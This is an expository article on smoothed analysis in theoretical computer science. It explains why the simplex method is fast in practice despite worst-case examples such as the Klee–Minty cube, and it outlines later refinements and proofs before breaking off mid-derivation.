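# Smoothed analysis: guarantees between the average case and the worst case

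## Worst-case and average-case guarantees, and the gap between them

Smoothed analysis is a method in theoretical computer science for judging how well an algorithm performs. An adversary picks the hardest input, random noise changes it slightly, and the analyst bounds the algorithm's expected running time on the changed input. Spielman and Teng (2001) introduced the method in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* to explain the success of the simplex method for linear programming, which engineers have relied on since the late 1940s although it takes exponentially many steps on some inputs. Two older methods, worst-case analysis and average-case analysis, had failed to explain why the simplex method works well in practice.

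Let C(x) measure the computation an algorithm does on input x, in seconds, arithmetic operations, or steps of a particular kind, as the analyst chooses. C(x) can vary even among inputs of the same size. In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, Roughgarden (2020) gives the example of two algorithms for sorting a list of N numbers. InsertionSort takes time proportional to N when the list is already in order, but N² in general, while MergeSort takes time proportional to N log N in both cases. To compare the two, one has to summarize each algorithm's values of C(x) as a single number for each input size.

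A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every allowed input, and so a bound on the maximum

W(N) = max C(x), over all inputs x of size N.

An average-case guarantee is a bound on the expected cost when inputs come from one fixed distribution D over the inputs of size N:

A(N) = E[C(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm's worst-case and average-case running times can differ greatly. Suppose an algorithm takes k² steps on every string of k bits except the string of all ones, on which it takes 2^k. For k = 50, its worst-case running time is about 10^15 steps. If all 2^k strings are equally likely, the bad string adds only 2^k × 2^−k = 1 step to the average, which is about k² + 1, or 2,501. The worst case grows exponentially with k and the average only polynomially (like a fixed power of k), which is where computer scientists conventionally draw the line between hopeless and efficient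 algorithms.

When inputs are real numbers and the distribution is continuous, each individual input has probability zero, so the analyst uses a *probability density* instead. This is a function p whose integral over any region of inputs is the probability that the input falls in that region. For a small region, the probability is roughly p times the volume. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has density 1 on that interval. If it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1 instead, the density is 10, because the total probability must still be 1. The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has its highest density at the mean, and the standard deviation determines how quickly the density falls away from there. Average-case cost is then the integral of C(x)p(x) over all inputs. If p never exceeds M, a region of volume V has probability at most MV, so a bound on the density limits how concentrated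 the distribution can be.

Worst-case analysis became the standard in computer science for good reasons. As Roughgarden points out, a strong worst-case guarantee certifies an algorithm for any application, so its users don't have to find out which inputs matter to them. Such a guarantee is also often easier to prove than an average-case one, and many basic problems have algorithms with excellent worst-case guarantees. Linear programming is the famous example of a problem where worst-case analysis is misleading.

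### Linear programs and the simplex method

A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear function of d variables subject to n linear inequalities:

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b.

Here x is the list of d unknowns, A is a table of numbers with n rows and d columns, b holds the n limits, and c holds the weights in the objective. According to *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the subject grew out of wartime logistics planning in the 1940s.

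A linear program with two variables can be drawn in the plane. One example is to maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a line, and together they leave a four-sided figure with corners (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,3). With d variables, the lines become flat walls and the figure becomes a *polyhedron*. Its corners, called *vertices*, are points where at least d walls meet. If the polyhedron is bounded, the objective reaches its maximum at some vertex, so it is enough to search the vertices.

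George Dantzig introduced the simplex method in 1947 to carry out that search. The method starts at a vertex found in a preliminary phase, moves along an edge to a neighbouring vertex with a higher objective value, and repeats. Each move is called a *pivot step*. The method stops when no neighbour has a higher value. Because the objective is linear and the polyhedron is convex, that vertex is optimal. Analysts usually count pivot steps as a proxy for running time.

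Often several neighbours are better, and a *pivot rule* determines which one the method moves to. Under Dantzig's rule, the method increases the variable that raises the objective most per unit of increase. Under Bland's rule, it increases the lowest-numbered variable that improves the objective. Under the steepest-edge rule, it follows the edge along which the objective rises most per unit of length. The simplex method is therefore a family of algorithms, and a theorem about one pivot rule need not hold for another.

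The choice of which variable to increase matters even on the four-sided figure. At (0,0), both variables raise the objective at the same rate. If ties go to the lower-numbered variable, Dantzig's rule leads to (1,0), then (1,1), then the optimum at (0,3), visiting every corner in three pivots. Increasing x₂ first would reach the optimum in one pivot.

### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that this kind of detour can grow exponentially. Kitahara and Mizuno (2011) simplified Klee and Minty's construction in *Klee-Minty's LP and Upper Bounds for Dantzig's Simplex Method*, and the figure above shows the two-variable case of their version. The three-variable case adds the constraints x₃ ≥ 0 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ ≤ 7, and maximises x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

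The resulting polyhedron is a squashed cube with six walls in three opposing pairs. Every corner lies on exactly one wall of each pair, so it can be labeled with three bits. The i-th bit is 0 if xᵢ = 0 and 1 if the i-th upper limit is tight. *Large Shadows from Sparse Inequalities* (2013) sets out this coding for a close relative of this cube. A pivot step flips one bit. Dantzig's rule, again breaking ties in favor of the lower-numbered variable, takes the following route from the origin.

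| Pivots so far | Corner (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Bits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 000 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 110 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0) | 010 | 3 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 1) | 011 | 4 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 3) | 111 | 5 |
| 6 | (1, 0, 5) | 101 | 6 |
| 7 | (0, 0, 7) | 001 | 7 |

The first three pivots repeat the two-variable route along the floor of the cube, where x₃ = 0. The fourth lifts the path to the sloping roof, where 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = 7. On the roof the objective equals 7 − x₁ − x₂, so a move that raises the objective on the floor lowers it on the roof, and vice versa. The method therefore retraces the floor route in reverse along the roof and ends directly above its starting point. It visits all eight corners, even though the last is a neighbour of the first.

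With each further variable, the path runs through the whole of the smaller cube, takes one step up, and runs through the smaller cube again in reverse. If T(d) is the number of pivots with d variables, then T(d) = 2T(d−1) + 1, and since T(1) = 1, this gives T(d) = 2^d − 1. With 50 variables the count is about 1.1 × 10^15, which would take a computer performing a million pivots a second about 36 years. The construction does not depend on the ties, because in the classical scaling, unequal weights in the objective make the method follow the same kind of path.

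The number of pivots depends heavily on the pivot rule and on the scaling. *U-Examples* (Hosseini, 2026), a survey of inputs built to defeat particular algorithms, tests several rules on the classically scaled cube. With 12 variables, Dantzig's rule takes 4,095 pivots, Bland's takes 465, a random choice among the improving pivots takes about 20 on average, and steepest edge takes one. Multiplying each inequality by a constant so that its coefficient vector has unit length leaves the linear program unchanged, but Dantzig's rule then takes only 23 pivots.

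Changing the pivot rule does not solve the problem, though. Researchers have since found examples on which Bland's rule, steepest edge and nearly every other deterministic rule analysed take exponentially many pivots, and Hosseini lists the existence of any polynomial pivot rule as an open question. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that the best known worst-case bound for a simplex method is for a randomized one. Its expected number of pivots grows no faster than 2 raised to a multiple of √(d log(1 + n/d)), which is less than exponential in d but far more than polynomial.

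### Pivot counts in practice

In practice, the simplex method does not show this worst-case behavior. Bach and Huiberts write that the number of pivots grows roughly linearly with the dimensions of the problem, and similar reports go back at least to Dantzig's 1963 book. According to Roughgarden, the method routinely solves programs with millions of variables and constraints. This regularity is empirical, and no theorem can establish it as it stands because the programs people solve in practice are not a mathematically defined class. Theorists have to substitute a model of inputs, and they disagree about which model to use.

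Worst-case guarantees are also a poor way to rank algorithms for linear programming. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time. Its worst-case guarantee is better than the simplex method's, but it is not competitive in practice. Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, have both a polynomial worst-case guarantee and good practical speed, but they have not displaced the simplex method. Linear programming is therefore not a hard problem in the worst-case sense, but we still need to explain why the simplex method does so well despite its terrible worst case.

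### Borgwardt's random programs

An alternative was to average over random inputs. In work from 1977 onwards, Karl Heinz Borgwardt drew the constraints of a linear program independently from a spherically symmetric distribution, which favours no direction in space. The standard example is a Gaussian centred at the origin. He proved that the expected number of pivots is polynomial under the shadow-vertex rule, in which the simplex method follows the outline of the polyhedron's two-dimensional shadow. For Gaussian constraints, Bach and Huiberts give the count as Θ(d^{3/2} √(log n)), where d is the number of variables, n is the number of constraints, and Θ means "grows in proportion to, up to constant factors". Doubling the number of variables multiplies this by about 2.8, while raising the number of constraints from a thousand to a million multiplies it by only about 1.4.

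Stephen Smale independently bounded the expected cost of a different simplex variant, also for a spherically symmetric distribution. Mordecai Haimovich and Ilan Adler allowed any matrix A and randomized only the direction of each inequality, "at most" or "at least", as if by a coin toss. Under this model, the expected length of the path from the worst vertex to the best is linear, which is close to what practitioners report. Their result described the path but did not provide a way to find its starting point. Later authors analysed complete algorithms under the same model and proved quadratic bounds. Spielman and Teng regard this work as a precursor to theirs because it takes a maximum over matrices of an average over coin tosses. But reversing an inequality changes a program drastically, so two sets of tosses give programs with almost nothing in common.

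### Why neither analysis satisfied anyone

A worst-case bound is a maximum over all inputs, so a single input can determine it. Klee and Minty's cube proves that no polynomial bound holds for Dantzig's rule on every linear program, but it does not show whether such programs arise in practice. Roughgarden calls the data model implicit in worst-case analysis "Murphy's Law", in which the input is whichever one the chosen algorithm handles worst. He considers this assumption sensible in security applications but rather paranoid elsewhere. Someone planning a delivery schedule, for example, does not know which pivot rule the solver uses and is not trying to make it slow.

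Average-case guarantees fail because they depend on the input distribution, and the distributions for which theorists could prove theorems look nothing like working linear programs. Most real programs are very sparse. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of non-zero entries in the constraint matrix below 0.1 per cent, whereas every entry in a Gaussian matrix is non-zero. The rows of a large Gaussian matrix also have nearly equal lengths and are typically nearly perpendicular to one another, and there is no reason why a refinery's production plan should share these properties. Spielman and Teng quote the mathematician Alan Edelman's warning that it is a mistake to link a random matrix with the intuitive idea of a typical one.

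Spielman and Teng explain why stronger results about the average, such as a proof that very long runs are extremely rare under Borgwardt's distribution, would still not guarantee that the simplex method is fast on real programs. The programs that resemble a particular real one form a small neighbourhood in the space of all programs, and that neighbourhood holds an exponentially small share of the total probability. The simplex method could be slow on every program in that neighbourhood, which might include all of an airline's scheduling problems, without noticeably changing the average.

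### The same question for learned systems

Machine learning raises the same difficulty. Roughgarden observes that theoretical work on it often resembles average-case analysis, since it models data points as independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on such draws and finds that it fails once in ten thousand. If the inputs are later chosen by other people, including customers with unusual needs and perhaps an attacker looking for failures, the measured rate is an average over the wrong distribution. A worst-case guarantee of no failures is false if even one input fails. How far the failure rate can rise above the measured rate depends on how tightly the people choosing the inputs can concentrate on the failing ones.

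## What smoothed analysis measures

In Spielman and Teng's definition, the adversary knows the algorithm and picks an input x, and chance adds an independent Gaussian error to each number in x. The smoothed cost is the expected cost when the adversary has chosen as well as possible:

S(N, σ) = max E[C(x + σ‖x‖g)], over all inputs x of size N.

Here g is a list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ‖x‖ measures the magnitude of x, such as its largest entry, and σ is the noise size. The expectation is over g. A smoothed guarantee is an upper bound on S(N, σ). For the simplex method, Spielman and Teng add noise to the constraints, A and b, but not to the objective c, which the adversary chooses.

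The factor ‖x‖ keeps the noise in proportion to the data. Multiplying every number in A and b by a thousand leaves a linear program unchanged, so without this factor an adversary could make the noise a thousand times smaller relative to the data.

An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if S(N, σ) is at most a polynomial in N and 1/σ. If the bound grows like 1/σ², halving σ quadruples the bound. Spielman and Teng considered requiring a polynomial in log(1/σ) instead, but thought this too close to a worst-case guarantee. If a linear program takes L bits to write down, noise of size 2^−L, or some fixed power of that, is too small to matter, and log(1/σ) is proportional to L. Anyone with an algorithm that met the stricter definition could therefore solve every linear program in time polynomial in its length by adding such noise. With a bound polynomial in 1/σ, the same method takes exponential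 time.

### Between the worst case and the average case

When σ = 0 there is no noise, and the smoothed complexity is the worst-case complexity W(N). If σ is so large that the noise is much larger than the adversary's numbers, the input is effectively a Gaussian random linear program centred at the origin, which is drawn from one of the distributions Borgwardt analysed.

Between these limits, and leaving aside the factor ‖x‖, more noise never helps the adversary. Gaussian noise of size 0.02 is the sum of Gaussian noise of size 0.01 and a further independent Gaussian shift. On average, a random shift cannot increase the running time more than the adversary's best shift would. For the same reason, a smoothed guarantee covers many input distributions at once. Suppose an airline's scheduling problems follow an unknown distribution, and staff introduce small Gaussian errors when they record the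 data. The expected running time over the airline's problems is an average over original inputs, so it cannot exceed the maximum over original inputs.

An average-case guarantee offers no such protection, because the region that the noise reaches around any one input is too small to affect the average much. Spielman and Teng put the radius of this region at about σ√N for an input of N numbers, and its volume at no more than about (σ√N)^N. Suppose instead that the noise is uniform and moves each of 100 numbers between 0 and 1 within a window of width 0.01. The possible results fill 0.01^100 = 10^−200 of the cube of all possible inputs. If the algorithm took 10^100 steps on every one of them, the average over the cube would rise by only 10^−100 steps. No average-case bound of practical interest could rule this out, but a smoothed bound rules it out for every such neighbourhood.

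The name comes from picturing running time as a landscape over the space of inputs. Blurring the landscape with a small Gaussian replaces the height at each point with a weighted average of nearby heights. Spielman and Teng describe the smoothed complexity as the highest peak after blurring. If that peak has height B, then for any input, at most 1% of perturbations lead to a running time above 100B.

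### Thin and thick sets of bad inputs

An example with a single number between 0 and 1 as input shows what the blurring removes. Suppose an algorithm takes one step on most inputs, but 2^20 = 1,048,576 steps on inputs in a "spike", an interval of width 2^−20 near the middle. The worst-case running time is 1,048,576 steps. If the input is uniform on [0,1], the spike contributes 2^20 × 2^−20 = 1 step to the expected running time and the other inputs contribute almost 1, so the average is about 2 steps.

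Suppose the adversary chooses the input, which is then moved uniformly at random within a window of width σ = 0.01. The adversary does best by placing the window over the spike. The input then lands on the spike with probability 2^−20/0.01 = 100 × 2^−20, so the spike contributes 100 steps on average and the smoothed cost is about 101. For any window at least as wide as the spike, the smoothed cost is close to 1 + 1/σ. This equals 2 when σ = 1, the uniform average, and about a million when σ = 2^−20, the worst case.

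Suppose instead that the algorithm takes 10,000 steps on a plateau of width 0.001, and one step elsewhere. The uniform average is 10,000 × 0.001 + 0.999, or about 11 steps. But if σ = 0.001, the adversary can place the whole window on the plateau, and the smoothed running time is 10,000 steps.

| | Spike (width 2^−20, cost 2^20) | Plateau (width 0.001, cost 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 2 | 11 |
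| Smoothed, σ = 0.1 | 11 | 101 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.01 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.001 | 1,001 | 10,000 |
| Worst case | 1,048,576 | 10,000 |

The plateau's worst case is about a hundredth of the spike's, but its smoothed complexity is roughly ten times higher at each of these noise sizes. Smoothing averages out a set of bad inputs only when the set is thin relative to the noise.

Many thin sets can also together form a thick one. If a hundred spikes are spaced evenly across [0,1], the uniform average is about 101. A window of width 0.01 covers at most the total width of one spike, so the smoothed cost is also about 101. If all hundred spikes lie within a stretch of width 0.01, the uniform average is the same, but the smoothed cost is about 10,001.

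When the input has more than one number, the set of bad inputs can extend across the whole space and still be thin. Manthey (2016), in *Algorithms Beyond the Worst Case*, bounds the probability of landing near a hyperplane, the set of inputs that satisfy a single linear equation. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ puts the input within distance t of a given hyperplane with probability at most t/σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. Exact coincidences, such as two coefficients being equal, define hyperplanes. With σ = 0.01, the chance of landing within a millionth of such a hyperplane is at most 1 in 10,000.

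### When the adversary chooses the distribution

René Beier and Berthold Vöcking introduced a variant in which the adversary chooses a probability density for each number in the input, with no separate noise step. No density may exceed a limit φ at any point. The numbers are then drawn independently from these densities, and the smoothed cost is the highest expected cost the adversary can cause.

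The limit φ corresponds to 1/σ. Uniform noise of width σ has density 1/σ, and a Gaussian with standard deviation σ has a peak density of about 0.4/σ. If the numbers must lie between 0 and 1, setting φ = 1 forces the adversary to use the uniform distribution, which gives an average-case analysis. As φ grows, the adversary can confine each number to a window of width 1/φ, and the guarantee approaches a worst-case guarantee.

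Proofs in this model rely on what Manthey calls the interval lemma: a number lands in an interval of width w with probability at most φw. With φ = 100, a number lands on the spike above with probability at most 100 × 2^−20, so the smoothed cost is again about 101. This bound holds whatever the shape of the density. The adversary could, for example, split the probability between two distant windows of width 0.005, which Gaussian noise does not allow. But the adversary cannot make two numbers vary together, because they are drawn independently. A similar limit on whole inputs, rather than single numbers, defines the α-smooth adversaries studied in machine learning.

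Gaussian noise and bounded densities both turn zeros into small non-zero numbers, which is a drawback when most of a linear program's entries are zero. Spielman and Teng therefore suggested *zero-preserving perturbations*, which add noise only to the non-zero entries. They also proposed *relative perturbations*, which multiply each entry by 1 + σg, with a separate Gaussian g for each. With σ = 0.01, an entry of 1,000 typically changes by about 10, an entry of 0.001 by about 0.00001, and a zero not at all. Spielman and Teng left open whether the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity under relative perturbations.

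### Why expected running time is fragile

The definitions so far all use an expected running time, and a few enormous values can dominate an expectation. Computer scientists want "polynomial time" to mean the same thing on different machines, even if one takes the square of the time another takes. Leonid Levin's *The Tale of One-way Functions* gives the example of recognizing palindromes, which takes linear time on a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with two tapes but quadratic time on a machine with one.

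The earlier algorithm needs 2^N steps on one string of N bits and N² on every other, so it averages about N² + 1. On a machine that squares all running times, the exceptional string takes 4^N steps and still has probability 2^−N, so the expected time is about N^4 + 2^N. For N = 50, the same algorithm's expected time rises from 2,501 to about 10^15.

The median running time avoids this problem but creates another. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, considers an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on 70 per cent of inputs and in exponential time on the remaining 30 per cent. Its median running time is polynomial, but it would be absurd to call the algorithm efficient.

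Levin solved this by requiring that long runs become rare fast enough. In an equivalent form of his definition, an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if, for some constant c > 0 and some polynomial p, the probability that it takes more than T steps is at most p(N)/T^c. The algorithm with one exceptional string meets this condition with c = 1, and if its running time is squared, it still meets the condition with c = 1/2.

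Bläser and Manthey (2012), in *Smoothed Complexity Theory*, extended this definition to smoothed analysis. Their inputs are strings rather than real numbers, so φ now limits the probability of any single string. If K different strings can result from the noise, φ runs from 1/K, which forces the uniform distribution, to 1, which lets the adversary pick one string outright. The product Kφ is therefore how many times more likely than under the uniform distribution the adversary can make a string. An algorithm runs in smoothed polynomial time if, for some c > 0 and some polynomial p,

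Pr[running time ≥ T] ≤ p(N) · Kφ / T^c

for every distribution the adversary may choose. They call the class of problems with such algorithms Smoothed-P. A problem belongs to it exactly when some algorithm never gives a wrong answer, gives up with probability at most δ, and takes time polynomial in N, Kφ and 1/δ. A bound on expected running time that is polynomial in N and Kφ is enough to put a problem in the class, so theorems of that form survive the change of definition.

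The definition is lenient, though, because it requires polynomial time only when φ is within a polynomial factor of 1/K, that is, when the distribution is not far from uniform. Bläser and Manthey reply that Spielman and Teng's theorem is similarly lenient. The theorem's bound is polynomial in N only if σ is at least 1 over some polynomial in N, and noise of that size leaves only about log N leading bits of each number intact.

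A result on graph colouring shows how permissive the definition is. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. The problem is to decide whether k colours are enough to give the two ends of every edge different colours. For k ≥ 3 this problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In Bläser and Manthey's model, an adversary chooses the graph, and each pair of vertices then has probability q of gaining an edge if it lacks one or losing its edge if it has one. Their algorithm first looks for k + 1 vertices that are all joined to one another, which would make a k-colouring impossible. If it finds none, it tries every colouring.

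When q is at least 0.1, large enough graphs are easy because the noise almost always creates such a group, which makes the answer no. The exhaustive search is then exponentially rare. When q is below 0.1, Kφ is so large that the definition allows an exhaustive search every time. With 20 vertices and three colours, Kφ exceeds 10^48, while there are only about 3.5 billion colourings to try. Membership in Smoothed-P therefore gives no useful time bound for lightly perturbed graphs.

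### Who moves first

In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the input before random noise perturbs it. An adversary who could see the noise first could subtract it in advance and still give the algorithm the worst case. Several other models also combine an adversary with randomness, but not always in this order.

In Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer's 1995 work on graph colouring, which Spielman and Teng describe as a discrete analogue of their own, an adversary proposes a k-colourable graph. As in smoothed analysis, random changes follow the adversary's choices. Each choice to include or omit an edge between different colour classes is reversed with some probability. Because no edge is added within a colour class, the graph remains k-colourable, unlike the graphs in Bläser and Manthey's model. Blum and Spencer found a polynomial-time algorithm that colours such graphs with k colours.

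Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian's model starts with a random graph that has a hidden solution, such as a k-colouring. The adversary may then alter the graph without destroying that solution, for instance by adding edges between vertices of different colours. Researchers call both this model and Blum and Spencer's *semi-random*, so the term does not specify whether the adversary acts before or after the random step. Bläser and Manthey note that results for models in which the adversary acts last do not fit easily into a theory of smoothed analysis.

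A *planted* instance has a hidden solution but no adversary, so analysing it is a form of average-case analysis. The planted clique problem starts with a random graph in which each pair of vertices is joined with probability 1/2, then joins every pair within a chosen group, the clique. The algorithm has to find the clique. With 10,000 vertices and a clique of 1,000, each member of the clique has about 5,500 neighbours and every other vertex has about 5,000, so the algorithm can simply pick the 1,000 vertices with the most neighbours.

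Roughgarden describes a semi-random version in which, after the random graph is generated, an adversary may delete edges that are not in the clique. These deletions can stop neighbour counts from revealing the clique, even though they seem only to make it stand out more. If the adversary deletes about 560 edges between each clique member and the rest of the graph, every vertex is left with about 4,940 neighbours. Similarly, suppose a random graph has two planted groups, with more edges within them than between them. An adversary who may only add edges within the groups and remove edges between them makes even partial recovery of the groups provably harder.

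In *random-order* models, the adversary again chooses the input first, but chance then changes only its order. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) surveys this approach for online algorithms, which must act on each item as it arrives. The measure of performance has the same structure as smoothed cost. *On the limitations of deterministic de-randomizations for online bipartite matching and max-sat* (2016) defines it as the algorithm's expected result under a random ordering divided by the best possible result, minimized over all inputs.

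The standard example is the secretary problem, in which an algorithm sees N different numbers one at a time and tries to stop at the largest. An adversary who controls the order can defeat any deterministic rule by putting a larger number later if the rule stops at the first number, and only smaller numbers later if it doesn't. If the order is random, the algorithm can reject the first half of the numbers and then stop at the first number larger than all of those. This succeeds whenever the second-largest number is in the first half and the largest is in the second half, which happens with probability just over 1/4 whatever the numbers are.

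Shuffling can change an input drastically, so random-order guarantees have no counterpart to σ. Shuffling also does not suit every problem. *Deterministically Simulating Barely Random Algorithms in the Random-Order Arrival Model* (2025) points out that when jobs have release times, a random permutation rearranges those times too, so the result no longer fits the real-time model.

Random-order guarantees also depend on the adversary not knowing the order in advance. *Robust Algorithms under Adversarial Injections* (2020) studies a mixed model in which some items arrive in random order and an adversary inserts others among them. One problem it considers is matching, where the algorithm selects edges of a graph so that no two share a vertex. Because the names of the vertices don't matter in this problem, an adversary who knew the random order could rename the inserted edges to fit it and reproduce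 exactly the instance that is hardest when the adversary controls the whole sequence.

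## Why the simplex method is fast on perturbed programs

Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity, meaning that its expected number of pivots is at most a polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n and 1/σ. Their polynomial was enormous, and other researchers have spent more than two decades reducing it. The central step of the simplest known proof is an argument about the perimeter of a polygon.

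The later papers fix the scale of the program in advance, where Spielman and Teng multiplied the noise by the size of the data. They assume that each constraint's row of A, together with its limit in b, has length at most 1, where length means the square root of the sum of the squares. Dividing the whole program by a constant always achieves this. Each of the n(d + 1) numbers then receives an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the solver's task is to

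maximise c·x subject to (A + G)x ≤ b + h,

where G and h hold the errors. The errors in one row of A have a typical length of σ√d. With 100 variables and σ = 0.01, that is 0.1, a tenth of the greatest length the adversary may give a row. As Bach and Huiberts point out, once σ exceeds 1/√d a row contains more noise than structure, so most research concerns smaller values of σ.

### The shadow vertex rule

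The theorem applies to a simplex method that uses the *shadow vertex rule*, which Saul Gass and Thomas Saaty introduced in 1955 and Borgwardt later used for his random programs. The rule needs a second objective, c′, for which the method already knows an optimal vertex. It gradually turns c′ into the real objective c through the mixtures (1 − λ)c′ + λc:

1. Set λ = 0 and start at the vertex that is optimal for c′.
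2. Raise λ until the current vertex is about to stop being optimal for the mixture. At that value of λ, the mixture has the same value all along one of the edges that leave the vertex.
3. Pivot along that edge. The vertex at the other end is optimal for slightly larger λ.
4. Repeat until λ = 1, when the current vertex is optimal for c.

Suppose each of three variables lies between 0 and 1, so the feasible region is a cube, with c = (1, 1, 1) and c′ = (−1, −2, −4). The origin is optimal for c′. The weights in the mixture are 2λ − 1, 3λ − 2 and 5λ − 4, which become positive at λ = 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. The method therefore pivots three times, to (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1).

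The name comes from picturing this path in the polyhedron's projection onto the plane that contains c and c′, which is like the shadow a distant lamp casts on a wall. The shadow is a polygon, and any vertex that is optimal for some mixture of c and c′ lands on its outline. Different pivots reach different corners, so the number of pivots is at most the number of corners. With the same two objectives, the ordinary cube casts a hexagon and the Klee–Minty cube casts an octagon. The Klee–Minty cube with d variables can cast a polygon with 2^d corners.

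Theorists favour the shadow vertex rule because they can tell which vertices it visits without following its path. Under Dantzig's rule, the vertex reached at step 50 depends on the previous 49 choices, all influenced by the same noise. Under the shadow vertex rule, a vertex is on the path exactly when it is optimal for some mixture. Spielman and Teng give this as their reason for studying the rule. Their intuition for why noise should help is that it makes a given corner of the polyhedron unlikely to be nearly flat, and the method makes real progress when it goes round a sharp corner.

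### Counting the corners

*A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Dadush and Huiberts, 2019) gives a proof short enough to outline in full. The proof sets every limit in b to 1 and adds noise only to A, so the constraints are aᵢ·x ≤ 1, where aᵢ is the i-th noisy row of A. It also fixes c and c′ before adding the noise.

The proof first replaces the shadow with a polygon that is easier to measure. It treats each row aᵢ as a point in d-dimensional space and defines Q as the smallest convex body that contains all n points. Suppose a vertex is optimal for a mixture y, and d constraints are tight there. Then y is a sum of those d rows with non-negative weights, since otherwise some edge would lead to a higher value. A ray from the origin in the direction y therefore passes through the face of Q whose corners are those d points. As the mixture turns from c′ to c, the ray turns within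 the plane W that contains both, and it passes through one such face for each vertex on the path. Each of these faces supplies one edge of the polygon Q ∩ W, so the number of edges bounds the number of pivots.

A convex polygon inside a circle of radius 1 has a perimeter of at most 2π, or about 6.28. If every edge is at least 0.01 long, the polygon has at most 628 edges. The same reasoning works for averages. For each set I of d constraints, let E_I be the event that I supplies an edge, and let ℓ be a lower bound on the average length of such an edge when it occurs. Then

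E[perimeter] = Σ Pr[E_I] · E[length | E_I] ≥ ℓ · Σ Pr[E_I] = ℓ · E[number of edges],

so the expected number of edges is at most the expected perimeter divided by ℓ. This approach comes from earlier work by Jonathan Kelner and Daniel Spielman.

Each row has length at most 1 before the noise is added, so the polygon lies in a circle whose radius is 1 plus the largest noise within the plane W. The polygon's expected perimeter is therefore at most 2π(1 + 4σ√(log n)), which is about 7.2 for a million constraints and σ = 0.01.

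Most of the proof goes into bounding ℓ. With three variables, each face of Q is a triangle with randomly perturbed corners, and W intersects it in a segment. The segment is short if the triangle is narrow in the direction of the cut, or if W crosses it near a corner.

- **Narrow faces.** Each corner moves independently along the direction of the cut, with standard deviation σ. In d dimensions, where the face has d corners, its longest chord in that direction is on average at least of order σ/√d.
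- **Clipped corners.** The noise density changes by no more than a constant factor when a point moves by about σ/√(d log n). A cut very close to a corner is therefore not much more likely than one slightly further in. On average, the actual cut is shorter than the longest chord by a factor no worse than about σ/(d√(d log n)).

Multiplying the two gives an average edge length of at least order σ²/(d²√(log n)). Dividing the perimeter by this length gives a bound on the number of edges of order

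σ^−2 d² √(log n),

plus a term without σ that matters when the noise is large.

The outline leaves out two complications. If a set of constraints almost never supplies an edge, assuming that it does could distort the noise severely, so Dadush and Huiberts treat separately every set whose probability of supplying one is below 2 divided by the number of sets. Together these sets add at most two edges to the expected count. Far from its mean, the Gaussian density also falls too steeply for the argument about clipped corners, so they replace its tails with ones that fall more slowly. The new distribution is so close to the Gaussian that the expected count hardly changes. The proof also works for Laplace noise, which already has such tails, but not for uniform noise, whose density drops abruptly to zero.

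Dividing the perimeter by the smallest average edge length can greatly overestimate the number of edges when most are long. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, therefore use angles to bound the number of short edges. Suppose that a convex polygon has perimeter 2π and that, going round it in one direction, the far end of each edge is at least γ from the line through the previous edge. Someone walking round the polygon then turns by at least γ/t at the start of each edge shorter than t. The turns add up to 2π, so there are at most 2πt/γ such edges. Because the perimeter is 2π, there are also at most 2π/t edges of length t or more. With t = √γ, the polygon has at most 4π/√γ edges in total.

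For γ = 0.0001, this bound allows 1,257 edges. The perimeter alone would allow 62,832, because each edge is only known to be at least 0.0001 long. The noise guarantees a γ of order σ³, ignoring factors of d and log n, so the bound is of order σ^−3/2.

### From a polygon to an algorithm

The argument so far assumes that c′ and the plane do not depend on the noise, and that the method is given a vertex that is optimal for c′. A real solver has to find its first vertex by examining the noisy constraints, so both the c′ it then uses and the plane depend on the noise.

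To solve this, Spielman and Teng treated the noise as the sum of a larger error and a much smaller one. The larger error almost settles the plane, and the smaller one is unlikely to change it much. They could then apply their polygon bound, which is of order σ^−6 d³n, to the smaller error, but the bound grows quickly as the error shrinks. In Bach and Huiberts' account, the bound for the whole algorithm is about nd times the polygon bound with σ replaced by σ⁵/(d^8.5 n^14), leaving out logarithms. This multiplies out to σ^−30 d^55 n^86, so most of the size of the original bound comes from the search for a starting vertex.

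Vershynin's *Beyond Hirsch Conjecture* avoids that problem by adding a random vertex instead of searching for one. The method first replaces every limit in b with 1, so that the origin satisfies all the constraints. It then adds d artificial constraints with a random orientation, chosen independently of the noise, and starts from the vertex where they meet. From there it follows a shadow path to the optimum.

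The attempt fails if the corner violates a real constraint or the artificial constraints cut off the true optimum. In Bach and Huiberts' version, the corner satisfies the real constraints with probability at least 0.9, and the true optimum remains feasible with probability at least 0.25. Both happen with probability at least 0.15, so fewer than seven attempts are enough on average.

The method still has to restore the real limits. It adds one more variable, t, and works with the constraints

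Ax + (1 − b)t ≤ 1.

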